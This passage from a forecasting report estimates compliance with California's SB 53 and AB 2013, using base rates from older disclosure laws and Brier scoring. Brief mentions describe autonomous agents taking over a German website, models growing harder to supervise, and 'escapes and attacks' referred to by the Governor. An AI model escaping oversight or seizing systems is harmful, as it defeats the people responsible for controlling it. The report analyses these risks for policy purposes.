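Eight publication duties from the earlier sections have rates of 41% (trial results on time), 46% (OSHA injury summaries), 54% (data brokers), 58% (Australian agencies), 60% (slavery statements), 76% (salary ranges), 87% (pay-gap reports) and 93% (hospital price files). They average 64%, with a standard deviation of 19 points:

0.64 × 0.36 / 0.19² − 1 ≈ 5

So the older record should count as much as data on about five firms. Some of the spread comes from researchers counting different things at different dates, which justifies a slightly higher weight. Ten is defensible when the older law closely resembles the new one, and two or three when the match is poor. With a weight of five, four firms that all failed to comply would lower a starting estimate of 70% compliance to 39%.

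A new case counts in full only if it is a separate decision by a typical firm. Seven registrations by one credit bureau count as one case. A company more visible than those in the forecast question might count as half a case.

### Forecast 1: large developers and SB 53 frameworks

The question is what share of large frontier developers will have a frontier AI framework on their websites on 31 December 2027. The first difficulty is identifying these developers, because California's law doesn't require the state to publish a list, and *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report, treats the law's coverage as still undecided.

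The developers in *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) can't be used to estimate what share of developers publish a framework, because the study covers only the twelve that have published one since the Seoul summit. New York's list of companies that have filed ownership statements, which starts in 2027, will be much better because New York defines a large developer almost the same way California does. It will still miss any company that ignores both states' laws.

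This forecast assumes seven covered developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and two unnamed companies that New York's list might add.

| Step | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start from British slavery statements | 60% | Record |
| Add 15 points for a handful of closely watched firms and a fine of up to $1 million | 75% | Judgment; pay-gap reports reached 87% when a regulator could write to every firm |
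| Update on the five named developers, all of which have frameworks, at half a case each | 83% | Calculation, with a weight of five; the half is a judgment |
| Use 83% for the two unnamed companies and 98% for the five that already publish | 94% on average | The 98% is a judgment |

The update in the third row is (3.75 + 2.5) / (5 + 2.5). The five developers count at half weight because they are the best known and published before the law required it, so their record likely overstates how well a little-known company would comply.

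The average of 94% is a rate that seven companies can't produce. If one is missing the share is 86%, and if two are missing it is 71%. It is therefore more useful to forecast the chance that all seven publish:

0.98⁵ × 0.83² ≈ 0.63

There is about a 94% chance that at most one developer fails to publish, so a fair range for the share that publish is 86% to 100%. The assumption of seven developers affects the chance that all of them publish more than it affects this range. With four unnamed companies instead of two, the average share falls only to 91%, but the chance that every developer publishes falls to 44%.

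**Complete and accurate frameworks.** Besides covering SB 53's ten topics, a complete framework needs a published justification for each material change. Zhu found that xAI had published no account of any of its four revisions. One of them, made between December 2025 and June 2026, contained 44 material changes by Zhu's count. The act doesn't define "material modification", and no authority has accused xAI of breaking this rule. But if that revision was a material modification and Zhu didn't miss a justification, one of the five best-known developers had a published framework that was incomplete.

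The other developers usually explained their revisions, though not in detail. Zhu traced individual commitments from one version to the next and checked whether a reader of the developer's own account would learn of each change. Of 392 material changes that came with some account, the reader would miss 64% on a strict test and 30% on a looser test that accepts a mention of the general kind of commitment. On the strict test, 70% of changes that weakened a commitment went unmentioned, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened one.

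An AI model did the first round of coding, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. The model coders disagreed most about where to draw the line between the two tests, so "between 30% and 64%" is safer than either figure. These omissions don't necessarily violate SB 53, which requires a justification and not a list of changes, but they show how little a document can disclose while still meeting the requirement.

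Zhu's data show no sign so far that SB 53 sped up the weakening of developers' commitments. About 75% of the traced changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, which is consistent with the law giving developers a reason to promise less. But the share was 78% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 72% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to settle whether the law had an effect, and developers knew it was coming, so they may have changed their commitments before it applied.

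A reasonable judgment is that 60% of the published frameworks will be complete, close to the 58% for hospital price files. For accuracy there is almost nothing to go on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardized external audits exist. A guess of 65%, with a range of 40% to 90%, gives

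0.94 × 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.37

and the range for accuracy alone stretches the result from 23% to 51%.

Nobody will be able to score the accuracy part at the end of 2027, because the first Illinois audits are not due until 2028. Anyone with a browser and saved copies can score the published part. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had changed the text of a framework file but kept the same label or address, and two of those changes were material. Developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, a law firm's summary, so the version on a website in December 2027 will often differ from today's. The question should also name the document that counts, because Anthropic has both its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework that follows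 the wording of the California act.

### Forecast 2: small developers and AB 2013 documentation

AB 2013 covers developers of any size, so someone has to build a list of them before anyone can measure compliance. One workable approach is to list companies with fewer than 50 employees that sell a generative AI product in the main app stores and state that they trained or fine-tuned the model. The forecast question is then what share of 200 companies drawn at random from that list will have training-data documentation on their own websites on 31 December 2027. The question should be void if xAI's lawsuit or a federal law has blocked AB 2013 by then.

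| Step | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start from California data brokers that posted any of their required figures | 54% | Record; same state, and no penalty for a missing figure |
| Subtract 19 points because the brokers had registered and so knew that the state regulated them, while many small AI companies may never have heard of AB 2013 | 35% | Judgment |
| Subtract 10 points because many small developers have no record of where their data came from | 25% | Judgment; only 3.47% of popular dataset cards on Hugging Face described their sources |
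| Update on early AI results | 25% | No change, because nobody has counted small developers |

Shen and colleagues examined only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and three such companies shouldn't move a forecast about firms with 20 employees.

With a weight of five, the beta distribution gives an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 5% and 50%. That range is embarrassingly wide, and the cure is cheap. A forecaster could pick 20 companies from the list and look at their websites. If three had posted documentation, to invent a result, the forecast would become

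(1.25 + 3) / (5 + 20) = 17%

and those 20 companies would count for four times as much as the entire older record.

The rate for complete documentation will be lower. Only about 17% of the brokers that posted something met every transparency requirement. AB 2013 asks for less precise information than the broker law does, so 40% is a plausible guess for small AI developers that post something. About 10% of all small developers would then have complete documentation.

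**The same forecast with stronger enforcement.** Suppose that early in 2027 California's attorney general writes to every small developer about AB 2013. In the randomized experiment on clinical trials, reminders produced results from about one in nine (11.6%) of those that would otherwise have stayed silent. If the effect is the same here,

25 + 0.116 × 75 ≈ 34%

Suppose the attorney general then threatens legal action against one in ten of the developers that are still silent, and 90% of those respond. The FDA's warning notices seem to have done slightly better, but the FDA chose the recipients. This adds

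66 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 6 points

and brings the forecast to 40%. Both the one in ten and the 90% are judgments.

The attorney general can write only to companies that the office can identify. If it had addresses for half of them, the same campaign would bring the forecast to about 32%. The app stores are better placed because they already have a contract with every company on the list. When the job site Indeed refused adverts that didn't state the pay, the take-up rate in New York State was about 94%. An equivalent rule in the app stores would bring the forecast to around 95%, though many of the documents would probably be only a sentence or two long. AB 2013 doesn't require the stores to adopt such a rule.

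### Forecast 3: the share of reportable incidents that developers report

This is the hardest of the three forecasts because the public can't see the reports or the incidents. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the local news site Mission Local.

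Of the critical safety incidents that frontier developers discover in 2027, what share will they report to the Office of Emergency Services on time? "Critical safety incident" should have the definition in force in December 2026.

| Step | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start from serious injuries that Michigan employers reported, 27% to 44% | 35% | Record |
| Subtract 15 points because most AI incidents hurt nobody, so no hospital or insurer has a record | 20% | Judgment |
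| Add 5 points for few developers, protected whistleblowers and some voluntary disclosures | 25% | Judgment |
| Update on OpenAI's alleged disclosure of 27 incidents out of 80, as one case | 26% | Calculation, with a weight of five |

The last row is (1.25 + 0.34) / 6. All 80 incidents came from one company with one set of lawyers and one policy, so they count as a single case. Treating them as 80 separate cases would raise the forecast to 33% and make it look far more certain than it is. Counting them as one gives an 80% range of 7% to 50%.

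The voluntary disclosures that justify the 5 points are also incomplete. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May 2026, in which autonomous agents took over a German website. SB 53 didn't cover the incident, so OpenAI had no duty under that law to report it.

According to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), developers have to report only the incidents they discover, and the lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's monitoring was inadequate. Boone reports that OpenAI's research found more capable models harder to supervise. If developers notice a shrinking part of what their models do, the state could learn less and less even if developers keep reporting the same share of the incidents they discover.

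**The state's incident reports.** According to the act's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research service, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized report each year from 2027. Each report covers only incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous one.

A report's total may include incidents that members of the public reported, and incidents involving less powerful models, which developers are encouraged but not required to report. It will omit unreported incidents. The 2027 edition should mostly cover 2026, so a forecast about 2027 can't be scored until the 2028 edition comes out. A sensible scoring date is 1 July 2028.

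The report can therefore provide part of the numerator but not the denominator. Estimating the share would require a second list to compare with it, built from whistleblowers, journalists, outside evaluators and documents from the lawsuit. The act also requires the attorney general to produce a yearly anonymized summary of employees' reports, but two anonymized totals aren't enough to tell which incidents appear on both lists. Lawmakers may see individual reports, though possibly redacted, according to CalMatters (2025), a California news site. Only people inside the state government could match the incidents.

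A yes-or-no question is easier to settle, such as whether the 2028 report will count at least one incident that a developer reported. Answering it takes an estimate of how many reportable incidents developers will discover in 2027. Two is a judgment with very little behind it. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent escapes and attacks, but nearly all of the known ones hurt nobody or happened during tests, which the definition mostly excludes. At a reporting rate of 26%, the expected number of reports is about 0.53. For rare and independent events, the chance of seeing none is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the expected number:

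chance of at least one report = 1 − e^(−0.53) ≈ 41%

The figure could be too low, since some developers will report incidents that don't qualify, just to be safe. About one in six of the Michigan employers' reports fell outside the researchers' definition.

If the legislature widened the definition so that 40 incidents a year were reportable, and developers still reported 26% of them, the state would receive about ten reports a year. California statutes usually take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a law passed in 2027 would normally first affect the 2028 count.

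### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The forecast for frameworks gave a 63% chance that all seven large developers would publish. If they all do, the score is

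(0.63 − 1)² = 0.14

and if even one does not, it is 0.63², or 0.40.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 63% should expect a score of about 0.23 for saying so (0.63 × 0.14 + 0.37 × 0.40). Saying 90% to sound confident would raise the expected score to 0.31, which is worse.

One question is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event correctly forecast at 63% should fail to happen more than a third of the time. A dozen questions would be better evidence, and the AI laws provide plenty, with several companies, three states and new models every few months. But a single act of Congress or court ruling could change many of the answers at once, so a bad score on ten related questions may reflect one mistake.

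The Brier score in this form works only for events, so rates need different treatment. For small developers, the forecaster could estimate the probability that at least a quarter of the 200 companies will have posted documentation, or record the gap between the forecast rate and the measured one.

### Common errors

Forecasters can easily mistake published documents for compliance, because documents are what outsiders can count. The forecasts for large developers are 94% for publishing a framework and about 37% for publishing a fully compliant one. Counting frameworks also misses changes in their contents. Google DeepMind's framework once gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration. Zhu reports that a later version refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. The company's announcement described its capability levels as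 "sharpened".

A law's first-month compliance rate can be lower or higher than later rates. Colorado's salary law had reached only about half of its eventual effect after a month, so a forecaster who counts New York's transparency reports in January 2027 may well underestimate the rate for December. SB 53's first-month rate may instead lead to an overestimate, because the largest developers covered by the law had frameworks before it began. That rate is better evidence about them than about the companies that will cross the threshold later.

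If the state's first report contains no incidents, that won't show that none occurred, though some people will conclude that it does. On the assumptions above, with two reportable incidents a year and a reporting rate of 26%, the chance of a zero is 59%. If developers reported every incident, it would still be 14%. A zero is therefore some evidence of under-reporting if incidents did occur, and some evidence of safety if developers are honest, but readers can't tell which from the report alone. Readers could also overestimate the number of incidents from a headline about the number of "submissions", because most of those could be routine paperwork. The state's reporting portal takes summaries of internal risk assessments as well as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and large developers send the summaries every three months unless they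 set another schedule.

A forecaster who starts from the well-known failures, which come to mind first, will expect too little compliance. The on-time rate for trial results, the data brokers' rate and the rate for OSHA summaries average 47%, compared with 64% for all eight publication duties. Even the list of eight probably leans towards failure. The same bias affects incident reporting. Honda and Cruise are famous because someone caught them, and a company that reported every crash on time for 11 years would not have made the news.
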